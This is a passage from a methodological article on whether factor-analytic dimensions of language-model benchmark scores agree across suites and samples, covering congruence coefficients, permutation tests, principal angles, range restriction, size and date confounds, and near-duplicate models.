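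Procrustes rotation also makes unrelated factors look more alike, especially when there are many factors and few benchmarks. Suppose two suites share four benchmarks and each has three factors. Each suite's factors span a three-dimensional space inside the same four-dimensional space, and any two such spaces must overlap in at least a plane. Rotation can therefore make two of the three directions agree perfectly, whatever the scores are.

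One safeguard is to fit the rotation on some of the shared benchmarks and calculate φ on the rest. With 20 shared benchmarks, the analyst could fit it on 12 and test it on the other eight, then repeat with other random splits. A second safeguard is to find out how much agreement the same procedure would produce by chance.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures chance agreement by breaking the link between the two suites:

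1. Match and rotate the factors, and calculate φ.
2. Shuffle the benchmark names in one suite, so that MMLU might get the loadings of HellaSwag, for example.
3. Match and rotate the factors again, and calculate the new φ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and count how often the shuffled φ is at least as high as the real one.

It is important to repeat the matching and rotation after every shuffle. Otherwise, the real φ benefits from them and the shuffled values don't.

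Four benchmarks have only 24 possible orders, so we can check all of them for the HELM example. Computed from the correlations with HELM's factors, φ for comprehension ranges from 0.89 to 0.98 across the 24 orders. The real order gives the highest value, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest possible with four benchmarks. For reasoning, φ ranges from 0.93 to 0.99, and the real order gives the second-lowest value, 0.93, even though the usual convention would count that as fair similarity.

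A low p-value also isn't enough to show that two suites share a dimension. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* warns that values of φ below 0.80 often pass significance tests, even for factors known to differ. An analyst claiming a shared dimension should therefore show that φ is both high and higher than chance would produce.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) applied this test to language models' questionnaire answers rather than their capabilities. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked the models to answer work questionnaires as those people. They then compared the factors in each model's answers with those in the answers of 263 real employees. For 10 of the 37 models, φ on a 17-question scale of work engagement was within the range that shuffled questions produced, so even a high φ is not clear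 evidence that those models reproduced the human pattern of loadings.

### Comparing whole spaces

Principal angles let an analyst compare all the factors at once, without pairing them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in the first suite's factor space and any direction in the second's. The next is the smallest angle between two directions that are each perpendicular to the one already chosen from the same space, and so on. If the columns of **Q₁** and **Q₂** are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two spaces, the singular values of **Q₁ᵀQ₂** are the cosines of the angles.

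*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses the same method to compare language models' weights before and after extra training. An angle of 0° means training left a direction unchanged, and an angle near 90° means the directions are almost as different as possible. If each suite has only one factor, the cosine of the angle is the absolute value of φ, so a φ of 0.95 corresponds to 18° and a φ of 0.85 to 32°. In the example with the two teams, both angles are 0° because the teams describe the same space.

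Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and checked the factors' stability using Procrustes rotation, principal angles and φ.

| Change to the analysis | Reported angle from the original factors |
|---|---|
| Leave out one benchmark at a time | At most 2.4° |
| Remove a random 30% of the models, five times | Below 14° |
| Extract nine or ten factors | At most 26° |
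| Extract six or seven factors | 43° to 60° |

They treat angles of up to 25° as strong similarity, which corresponds to a φ of at least 0.91. However, their formula is for the smallest principal angle, while their claim that every factor reappeared depends on the largest. It isn't clear which angle the 14° refers to. The comparisons also reuse most of the data. Each reduced sample still contains 42 of the original 60 models, and leaving out one benchmark keeps the other 43. These are good checks on a single suite, but they would be too easy a test of whether another suite has the same factors.

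Maimon and colleagues also compared the factors with the components from PCA on the same table, and φ ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. Two teams using different methods could therefore disagree about most of the dimensions even with identical data, which is a good reason to use the same method for both suites.

Principal angles weight weak and strong dimensions equally. Two suites might have a first angle of 5° and a third of 70° only because the third dimension is mostly noise. To judge an angle, the analyst needs to compare it with the corresponding angle between two samples from the same suite.

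*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind. It measures the angle between language models' ratings and human ratings and, where possible, compares it with the angle between different human raters. It also includes a permutation baseline. For benchmark suites, the split-half check from the previous section can serve as the baseline. If two halves of HELM differ by 60° on the third dimension, a 65° difference between HELM and another suite is little evidence that the suites measure different things.

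### Baselines within one suite

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the earlier questionnaire study with five factors, shows that the choice of split matters. Contreras wrote 300 questions about habits such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests, and gave each question 30 times to each of 25 language models from 17 developers. One of the five factors was verbosity.

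The first check compared factors from the first 15 rounds of answers with those from the last 15. The values of φ ranged from 0.957 to 0.976, above the usual threshold for treating factors as equal. But both halves covered the same 25 models, so this check mainly shows that the models answered consistently. It can't show whether other models would produce the same factors.

For the second, more demanding check, Contreras removed one developer at a time, repeated the analysis and recorded the φ of the factor that had changed most. The median of these 17 values was 0.981, but φ for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. The verbosity factor depended heavily on one company's models, which the median alone does not show.

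Even a factor that passes such checks may not measure what its name suggests. Contreras also asked 151 people to rate samples of the models' writing. Across the five factors, the average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and these ratings was only 0.09. Benchmarks test performance more directly than questionnaires do, but their factors can also be misnamed. A high φ shows that a pattern of loadings is stable, but it doesn't show that "reasoning" is the right name for that pattern.

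### Measurement invariance

The methods so far compare the results of two separate analyses. Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis fits one factor model to two groups at once and tests how much of it they can share. The groups here could be the models in HELM and the models in the leaderboard, with the shared benchmarks as columns. With one factor, the equation from the first section gains an intercept:

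score = intercept + (loading × factor) + error

The intercept is the expected score of a model whose value on the factor is zero. At each level in the table, the analyst requires more parts of the equation to be equal across the groups, while keeping the requirements of the level above.

| Level of invariance | What else must be equal | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks load on which factors | Saying that the groups have the same broad structure |
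| Metric | Loadings | Comparing how the factor relates to other variables, such as model size |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Comparing the groups' average factor scores |
| Strict | Error variances | Treating the benchmarks as equally precise in both groups |

After each step, the analyst checks whether the model fits much worse. A common rule is to reject the new restriction if CFI falls by more than 0.01. The test uses loadings in the units of the original scores, since standardized loadings can differ between groups just because abilities vary more in one group.

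As Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė explain, psychologists treat a translated questionnaire as a separate instrument and test it for invariance. A benchmark with two testing protocols is similar. If HELM's prompt lowered every model's MMLU score by five points, the intercept would change but the loading wouldn't. The benchmark would still measure the same ability, although factor scores from the two suites wouldn't be directly comparable. If the prompt lowered only the scores of weak models, because they can't match letters to answers, the loading would change too.

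However, these tests need large samples. Kaufman (2012) used multi-group analysis on two sets of tests of mental ability and school achievement. One sample had 2,520 people in six age groups (an average of 420 per group), and the other had 4,969 in four (about 1,240 per group). The leaderboards have enough entries, at least before near-copies are removed, but HELM's 29 models are far too few.

### Suites that share models

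Two suites can be compared without any shared benchmarks if the same models have been run on both. The simplest approach is to correlate the models' factor scores from one suite with their factor scores from the other. But factor scores contain error, which weakens the correlation, just as noise did for the short MMLU maths tests.

For the second version of the leaderboard, Federiakin reports a reliability of 0.58 with raw scores and 0.79 with scores corrected for guessing. Two suites that each had a reliability of 0.79 would correlate at only about 0.79, even if they measured the same ability.

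Small samples are also a problem. HELM Lite and Ruan's base-model sample appear to share ten models. If factor scores correlated at 0.90 across ten independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98. With 40 models, it would run from about 0.82 to 0.95.

If the suites share benchmarks, the analyst should remove them from at least one suite before comparing factor scores. Otherwise, the two sets of scores are partly computed from the same results. With many positively correlated benchmarks, any two positively weighted sums of the same benchmarks are almost certain to agree, a result called Wilks' theorem.

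For suites without common benchmarks, and with roughly equal correlations within each suite, there is a quick way to estimate how closely their general factors correlate:

factor correlation ≈ average correlation between suites / √(average correlation within suite 1 × average correlation within suite 2)

If one suite contains the two maths benchmarks from the invented table and the other contains the two language benchmarks, the estimate is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. This is slightly higher than the 0.56 for the observed components, but still far from 1.

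### Inter-battery factor analysis

Inter-battery factor analysis looks for all the factors that two suites share, not just a general one. It uses only the correlations between benchmarks in different suites. A factor that affects only one suite can't create such correlations, so it drops out. Benchmark-specific variance drops out too, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate communalities.

The method assumes that **R₁₂**, the table of correlations between the suites, equals **L₁L₂ᵀ**, where **L₁** and **L₂** hold each suite's loadings on the shared factors. The number of shared factors is the number of singular values of **R₁₂** that are clearly above zero. The analyst can then rotate the factors separately in each suite and calculate how they correlate.

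Here are two ways to divide the four invented benchmarks into suites.

| Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Correlations between suites | Singular values | Shared factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Reading | Algebra, Summaries | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.3 and 0.3 | 2 |
| Arithmetic, Algebra | Reading, Summaries | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 and 0 | 1 |

In the first case, each suite has a maths benchmark and a language benchmark, so the analysis finds both dimensions. In the second, the contrast between maths and language disappears because neither suite contains both. The models and scores are the same in both cases, so a failure to find a shared dimension may come from what one suite leaves out.

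Kristof (1965), in *Orthogonal Inter-Battery Factor Analysis*, developed a method that separates the factors common to two sets of tests from those specific to one. For language models, this method would be more informative than a single agreement score because it could show, for example, that two suites share two dimensions and that one of them also has a coding dimension.

### General factors in human test batteries

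The best-known comparison of this kind comes from research on human intelligence. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, used results from 436 adults who had taken three batteries of tests:

- the Comprehensive Ability Battery, with 14 tests
- the Hawaii Battery and some extra tests, 17 in all
- the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, with 11 tests.

Different researchers had developed the batteries, and no two tests were exactly the same. Johnson and colleagues analyzed each battery separately and settled on five narrower factors in each of the first two and three in the third. They then put a general factor above each battery's narrower factors and estimated the correlations between the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

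They also replaced the three general factors with a single one. This raised χ² by only 5.8 for three extra degrees of freedom, which is not a significant loss of fit. The correlations are between the factors, with measurement error removed, so people's actual scores on the batteries would correlate less strongly.

The narrower factors matched less well. The Comprehensive Ability Battery had a verbal factor but no specifically spatial one, while the Hawaii Battery had a spatial factor but no specifically verbal one. Johnson and colleagues also found leftover correlations between tests in different batteries, for example in memory span and verbal fluency. A general factor can therefore be almost identical across suites even when the suites yield different narrower factors.

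Many of the participants were related, a problem that also arises in samples of language models. The sample included 128 pairs of twins raised apart, along with spouses and other relatives. The researchers didn't adjust the factor analysis for this. They expected the relatedness to make the factor model appear to fit better than it should, but to have little effect on the correlations.

A later study, *Still just 1 g* (2008), repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. Almost all the correlations between the batteries' general factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four similar tasks about patterns, and the lowest was 0.77. A suite of a few similar benchmarks could also correlate less strongly with other suites, even if language models have a general factor.

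### Linking suites that have nothing in common

If two suites share neither models nor benchmarks, someone has to collect new scores. One option is to run a set of models on both suites. The models should come from many families and have different strengths, since models that differ only in overall level can reveal only a general dimension. The analyst can then use inter-battery analysis.

The other option is to add the same benchmarks to both suites. In a 1987 study described by Johnson and colleagues, Thorndike did this with human tests. Thorndike made six batteries of eight tests each, then inserted 17 other tests into every battery, one at a time. For each pair of batteries, Thorndike correlated the 17 tests' loadings on the general factor of one battery with their loadings on that of the other. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83.

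This design would suit language models well, because fatigue doesn't limit how many benchmarks they can take. An ordinary correlation between the loadings also avoids the main weakness of φ, because it isn't inflated when all the loadings are positive. But the added benchmarks have to cover the dimensions in question. Seventeen maths benchmarks, for example, would provide almost no link for a language dimension.

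## Checking whether the dimensions depend on the models sampled

Two teams can run the same benchmarks and find different dimensions, because the correlations between benchmarks depend on which models the teams test. Before comparing dimensions across suites, an analyst needs to know how much each dimension depends on the models sampled.

### How code models create a programming dimension

Ruan and colleagues warn that an analysis like theirs depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks, and their own score table illustrates this. It includes seven general-purpose models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Across these seven, scores on HellaSwag and the programming benchmark HumanEval correlate at 0.98. Adding four CodeLlama models and two StarCoder2 models, all built for writing code, lowers the correlation to 0.65.

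Among the six code models alone, HellaSwag and HumanEval scores correlate at 0.92. Adding these models to the sample lowers the overall correlation because they score much higher on HumanEval than Qwen1.5 models with similar HellaSwag scores.

| General model | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Code model | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.491 | 0.116 | StarCoder2 3B | 0.476 | 0.317 |
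| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 0.614 | 0.183 | CodeLlama 7B | 0.608 | 0.335 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.785 | 0.348 | CodeLlama 70B | 0.782 | 0.549 |

When two standardized benchmarks correlate at r, the second principal component explains (1 − r)/2 of the variance. This share is less than 1% for the Qwen1.5 models and 18% for all thirteen models. An analyst would drop the second component if they had only the Qwen1.5 models, but might keep it and interpret it as programming ability if they had the mixed sample.

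The size of such a dimension depends on the mix of models sampled. Suppose a fraction q of the models are programming specialists, which score d points higher on programming than other models of the same general ability. If the two groups are equally able in general, this difference adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance of the programming scores. The added variance is zero when none or all of the models are specialists, and largest when half are. In Ruan and colleagues' sample, 14 of the 77 models come from families built for code. If every developer trained its models heavily on code, the programming dimension could nearly vanish, even though all the models had become better at programming.

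The same table could produce a multilingual dimension. The largest model in the multilingual XGLM family scores 0.59 on Winogrande and 0.70 on XWinograd, its multilingual counterpart. Phi-1.5, trained largely on synthetic text, scores 0.72 on Winogrande and 0.51 on XWinograd. Removing a few models like these would make the two benchmarks look more alike.

The programming dimension still reflects a real difference, because CodeLlama models program better than their HellaSwag scores suggest. But a suite tested only on general-purpose models can't reveal it, however many coding benchmarks the suite contains. If a second suite shows no programming dimension, the analyst should check whether any of the models tested are unusually good or bad at programming for their overall level.

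### Range restriction

Correlations also weaken when the sampled models cover only part of the range of ability. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose a general factor accounts for 90% of the variance in each of eight benchmarks and the remaining 10% is specific to each benchmark. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 0.90. Now suppose a second team tests only models of similar ability, so the standard deviation of the general factor is 30% of what it was. Its variance falls to 0.9 × 0.3², or 0.081, while the specific variance is still 0.1. The correlation falls to 0.081 / 0.181, or 0.45.

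In general, if the standard deviation of the general factor shrinks to a fraction k of its original value, a correlation of r becomes

k²r / (k²r + 1 − r)

| Spread of general ability | Correlation between benchmarks | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 91% |
| 60% | 0.76 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.45 | 52% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 20% |

The benchmarks measure the same ability with equal precision in every row, so one team could report 91% and another 52% without disagreeing about how the benchmarks work.

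Range restriction can change the number of dimensions too. Suppose four of the eight benchmarks test maths and four test language. The general factor accounts for 70% of each benchmark's variance, a maths or language factor for 20%, and benchmark-specific variance for 10%. The first two eigenvalues are 6.5 and 0.9, so the Kaiser rule, which keeps dimensions with eigenvalues above 1, keeps one. If the standard deviation of general ability shrinks to 30% of its original value and nothing else changes, the eigenvalues become 3.9 and 2.5, and the rule keeps two. A team that sampled the narrower range of models would therefore report a contrast between maths and language that a team with the wider range would drop.

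When the sampled models instead span a very wide range of training compute, almost any two benchmarks will correlate strongly, and narrower dimensions will seem small by comparison. In Ruan and colleagues' sample, the largest Llama 3 model took nearly 50,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest Pythia model.

Selecting models by their average score can also make abilities look like trade-offs when they rise together across models in general. Among models with the same average, a model that is better than the others at maths must be worse at something else. If every model has the same average standardized score on five benchmarks, the sum of the five scores doesn't vary. Its variance is 5 + 20r̄, where r̄ is the average correlation between benchmarks. This must be zero, so r̄ is −0.25. Analysing only the top entries on a leaderboard can produce a weaker form of this effect.

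To compare two samples fairly, an analyst should report the standard deviation of each benchmark in both. Loadings in the original score units are more comparable across samples than standardized ones, as in the tests of measurement invariance described earlier. In the example with eight benchmarks, a one-point difference on the general factor corresponds to the same difference in a given benchmark's score in both samples, although the standardized loadings fall.

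### Is the general factor just model size?

In a group of children aged five to fifteen, the older ones would do better on almost every test. Scores on different tests would therefore correlate strongly, even if they correlated only weakly among children of the same age. Size may have a similar effect on language models, which is why Kearns considers the general factor largely a proxy for size.

One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in Kearns's raw BIG-Bench Hard scores and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 question sets. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and a curve based on the logarithm of the parameter count explained 47% of the variance in their scores on this factor.

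Kearns then built what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It includes size as an influence on each factor:

factor score = (w × log of parameter count) + remainder

transformed benchmark score = (loadings × factor scores) + error

Here the coefficient w measures how strongly size affects the factor, and the transformation is the logit with a correction for guessing. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. In this version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that including size showed that the general factor is illusory.

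But as the earlier comparison of raw and transformed scores showed, the dominant factor splits even without any information about size.

| Scores | Size included? | Largest factors' shares of shared variance | Variance in each factor explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

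Adding size to the transformed version changed the shares by at most one percentage point. The new factors also track size about as closely as the old one. Size explains 55% of the variance in the structured model's second factor, compared with 47% for the factor that Kearns considers a proxy. If tracking size made a factor illusory, the new factor would be at least as suspect.

A more direct test is whether the benchmarks still correlate among models of the same size. Kearns predicted each set of scores from size, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance. Parallel analysis gave six dimensions instead of five. So size accounts for some of the correlation between benchmarks, but a strong general dimension remains after controlling for it.

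A rough calculation also suggests that model size isn't the only reason benchmarks correlate. For size alone to produce a correlation of 0.64 between two benchmarks, it would have to explain about 64% of the variance in each. In Kearns's data, it explains between 12% (a logic puzzle about who is lying) and 52% (a test of humorous misspellings).

Kearns's other evidence is weaker than it first appears. Including model size improved the Bayesian information criterion for the transformed scores by more than 3,000 points, a very large difference, but this shows only that size helps predict the factors. The same thing would happen if general ability were real and larger models had more of it. Including size also made the absolute fit slightly worse, raising the RMSEA from 0.062 to 0.068.

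Kearns also compared how well different methods predict new scores. Leaving out each of the 19 question sets in turn, Kearns used each method to estimate the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between those capabilities and scores on the left-out set, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from it.

| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
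|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| PCA | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had lower error than PCA on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A paired test is more suitable because both methods predict the same sets, and it gives a p-value of about 0.18 on Kearns's published errors. About 70% of the total improvement came from one set of questions about when a person could have visited a place. The methods also differed in more than their structure, since PCA estimated capabilities from raw scores and the structured model used transformed ones.

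The last row is more informative. Size alone predicted far worse than PCA, even though one component dominated the PCA results. If that component were just a noisy measure of size, size itself should have predicted at least as well.

Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, though. BLOOM is about 350 times larger than Qwen1.5 0.5B but scores lower on MMLU, because the Qwen model is newer and was trained on far more data. Some of the correlation that remains in Kearns's results could come from the amount or quality of training data, which the analysis didn't control for.

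If larger models score higher because they have more general ability, controlling for size also removes part of that ability. Kearns notes that the study is observational and can't establish causes. But it does show that two suites may agree on a general factor partly because both were run on models of very different sizes, so an analyst should report the agreement with and without size removed.

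### Change over time

Release date can inflate correlations in the same way, since newer models tend to be better at everything. This could explain part of the first component's 90% share in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. David Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed how far each of the 19 models scored above or below each line. The five benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

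Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. After its effect was removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. The general dimension is therefore not just a result of models improving over time, at least in this small sample.

Krakauer also claims that the general factor itself has risen and fallen. For this part of the analysis, Krakauer divided the models into periods and used four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

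| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes this to developers at first following the same recipe of larger models and more data, then beginning to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering. That is plausible, but the samples are too small to test it. With four models there can be at most three components, and the first would typically explain about 60% of the variance even if the scores were random, so the 64% for the latest period is close to what noise would give. Krakauer calls the second dimension in that period only suggestive, and parallel analysis found no second dimension in any group large enough to test.

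The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is also uncertain. Even with seven independent models, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% confidence interval from about -0.05 to 0.96. Range restriction could explain the fall too. By the formula above, the average correlation would drop from 0.90 to 0.73 if the spread of general ability shrank by 45%. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences between architectures, but it could also have come from comparing models from a shorter period, on benchmarks that many of them had nearly mastered.

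Krakauer also argues from the correlations that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of -0.24, and Krakauer interprets such negative correlations as trade-offs between abilities. However, the first component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it gives every model nearly the same average. As shown above, the remaining correlations must then average about -0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs. The pattern among the pairs may still be meaningful, since GSM8K and HumanEval stayed positively correlated, as did MATH and GPQA Diamond.

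Krakauer checked how much each model affected the result by leaving out one at a time. With five benchmarks, leaving out DeepSeek V3 turned the first component the most, by 5.6 degrees. When the models were added in order of release, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees, a change Krakauer calls "the great rotation". But even 6.4 degrees corresponds to a congruence coefficient of 0.99, so the component barely changed. Leaving out one model at a time is a useful check, but it will seldom reveal much about the first component when all the weights are positive and nearly equal.

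### Fine-tuned copies and shared base models

Open leaderboards contain near-copies because users fine-tune a base model on extra data, merge models by combining their parameters, or quantize a model by storing its parameters less precisely. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls the result pseudo-replication.

Survey statisticians have a formula for roughly how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth:

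effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of entries, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between entries in the same cluster. A leaderboard with 4,000 entries in 40 families of 100 and a ρ of 0.8 would have an effective sample size of only about 50. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for factor analysis, but a confidence interval that treats the 4,000 models as independent would be far too narrow.

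Copies can also change the result itself by giving more weight to popular models. In the example with seven Qwen1.5 models and six code models, HellaSwag and HumanEval correlated at 0.65. If each Qwen1.5 model appeared ten times with identical scores, the leaderboard would have 76 entries instead of 13. The correlation would rise to 0.89 and the second component's share would fall from 18% to 5%, making a programming dimension harder to see.

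Ilić and Gignac cut their sample to 591 models partly for this reason, whereas Kearns kept 4,395 entries without removing near-copies. Hardy and colleagues also kept almost all entries, 4,287 from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, but tried to measure how much the entries' origins mattered. They used generalizability theory, which divides the variance in scores among possible sources, here the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture and the type of deployment (such as base or chat model).

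| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

The benchmark's share reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which don't affect how models compare on any one of them. Excluding that share, the contributor accounts for about 15% of what remains, more than architecture and deployment type together. The researchers caution that "contributor" is a grouping based on the leaderboard's records, which also captures differences in training data, documentation and unrecorded methods. The result therefore doesn't show that a particular person or company caused the scores. Still, two leaderboards with different contributors could show different patterns, even if they listed the same architectures.

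The study also examined whether size has a stable effect. Hardy and colleagues let the slope of scores on size vary with the benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type. They then calculated a reliability:

reliability = (average slope)² / [(average slope)² + variance of the slopes]

For ordinary benchmark scores, this was 0.53, so the standard deviation of the slopes was almost as large as their average. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative, meaning that larger models did worse in that setting.

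The reliability for the general factor was 0.97, but Hardy and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't interchangeable. The 0.97 is based on how much the slopes vary between random samples of questions, so it is mainly evidence that the link between size and the general factor doesn't depend on which questions they used. Apart from the general factor, only the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose substantially with size.

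Instruction tuning had large effects on some of the narrower factors. Entries that used a chat template, a sign of such tuning, scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following. They tended to score lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, though that estimate was less reliable. A sample that mixes tuned and untuned models can therefore produce an instruction-following dimension, just as a mix of general and code models can produce a programming one. The instruction-following dimension would probably be smaller in a sample of only tuned models.

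Hardy and colleagues also tested six possible factor structures on the answers to individual questions. They preferred a bifactor model, with a general factor and one factor for each benchmark. But every structure left correlations between the answers to some pairs of questions unexplained. Flexible structures also still fit well after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks. Shared evaluation methods or overlapping content could explain this.

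Copies of the same model could also contribute to the correlations between questions. If hundreds of entries descend from a base model that happens to answer two unrelated questions correctly, those questions will correlate. The researchers adjusted for contributors in later steps but not when comparing the factor structures. The comparison is worth repeating with one entry per base model.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (ICML 2025) treats the base model as a confounder, something that affects several capabilities and makes them look related. A strong base model can raise both the instruction-following and maths scores of every model built from it, even if neither ability affects the other. The study covered more than 1,500 models and the same leaderboard's six benchmarks. After controlling for the base model, it found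 three linked factors, with general problem-solving influencing instruction following, which influences mathematical reasoning.

This is a better approach than treating all 1,500 models as independent, but the causal direction remains uncertain because it comes from a statistical model that assumes scores are linear functions of a few factors, which may be wrong. Researchers could test the direction more convincingly by training copies of the same base model to follow instructions, without adding any maths, and seeing whether their maths scores rose.

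Controlling for the base model also changes what the analysis measures. If we subtract each family's average from the scores of the seven Qwen1.5 and six code models, HellaSwag and HumanEval correlate at 0.98 again, and the programming dimension disappears. This result is right for studying how models within a family differ, but it would mislead someone choosing between Qwen1.5 and CodeLlama, because the adjustment removes the average difference between the two families. An analyst should therefore report between-family and within-family dimensions separately.

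Estimating the dimensions on which model families differ requires many families. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) give each family its own set of hidden abilities, then add the effect of each model's size and training data. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family has only a few models. The proof assumes that their statistical model is correct, but it suggests that, when collecting data, ten models from ten new families are usually more informative than a hundred new versions of the same model.

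### A procedure for testing dependence on the sample

An analyst can test a suite as follows, and should use the same steps for both suites in a comparison.

1. **Record where each model came from.** List its base model, developer, size, release date and type of tuning. For a merged model, list all the parents.
2. **Remove near-duplicates.** Keep one entry for each combination of base model, size and type of tuning, and choose it by a rule that ignores the scores, such as the earliest release. If the records are incomplete, compare the models' answers to individual questions. Two models that give the same wrong answers unusually often are probably related.
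3. **Leave out one family at a time.** Repeat the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the number of dimensions. Align the new loadings with the original ones and record the lowest congruence coefficient for each dimension.
4. **Split the sample by size, then by date, then by tuning.** Keep each family on one side of the split where possible. Splitting by size will separate members of the same family, so this check needs particular care.
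5. **Allow for range restriction and chance.** Report the standard deviations in each part and compare loadings in the original score units. Then compare the difference between the two parts with the differences between random halves of the same size.
6. **Remove size and date statistically.** Run the analysis with and without their effects, and do the same for the average of each family. Each version answers a different question, so none of them should replace the original.
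7. **Report the range of results.** Give the lowest and highest values for the number of dimensions, the first dimension's share and the congruence coefficients. Name any family whose removal makes a dimension disappear.

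## How far the published analyses agree

Most published analyses find one general dimension that accounts for much of the difference between models, but they agree far less about the smaller dimensions. The table compares the main analyses, starting with those based on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It includes *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied PCA to the scores behind its own capability index.

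| Analysis | Suite | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Dimensions | First one's share | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | Leaderboard v1 | 1,232 | Over 20 question sets | Factor analysis | 1 | 85% | General |
| Ilić and Gignac | Leaderboard v1 | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | 2 | 66% | General; reading and knowledge |
| Huang and Gu | Leaderboard v1 | 5,055 | 858 questions | Factor model of single answers | 3 | – | Maths; common sense; truthfulness |
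| Ruan and colleagues | Mostly leaderboard v1 | 77 | 8 | PCA | 3 | Nearly 80% | General; reasoning; programming |
| Kearns | Leaderboard v2 | 4,395 | 19 question sets | Factor analysis | 5 | 72% raw, 41% transformed | – |
| Hardy and colleagues | Leaderboard v2 | 4,287 | 6 | Bifactor model of single answers | 7 | – | General; one per benchmark |
| Burnell and colleagues | HELM | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 3 | 33% | Comprehension; language modelling; reasoning |
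| Holm and colleagues | Danish suite | 83 | 8 | PCA and factor analysis | 1 | 75% | Ability in Danish |
| Maimon and colleagues | Their own | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | 8 | – | Eight skills, listed below |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Artificial Analysis | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% | General |
| Krakauer | Public scores | 19 | 5 | PCA | 1 | 90% | General |
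| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | – | Up to 39 | PCA | 1 or 2 | About 50% | General; "Claudiness" |
| Zhu | Public scores | 96 | 12 | PCA and factor analysis | 1 or 3 | 79% | General, or tool use, academic knowledge and hard reasoning |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Public scores | 84 | 133 | Matrix completion | 2 | 78% to 90% in complete blocks | General; a lean towards some domains |

Six of the fourteen analyses use the same leaderboard, although its two versions have different benchmarks. The shares are only roughly comparable, because some are percentages of total variance and others of shared variance. Second-hand figures can also be wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, for example, attribute the 85% to the study of 591 models, which reported 66%.

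HELM's 33% is low because the rotation divided the general dimension among three correlated factors. The average correlation between HELM's 27 benchmarks was 0.56, so a plain average of the standardized scores would capture (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component would capture at least that much.

Epoch AI's share of about half is low for a different reason. Its benchmarks have less in common than a set of exam questions because they include video questions, computer-aided design, games and agent tasks. The main weights on its first component are still all positive and range only from 0.19 to 0.30.

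### The number of dimensions

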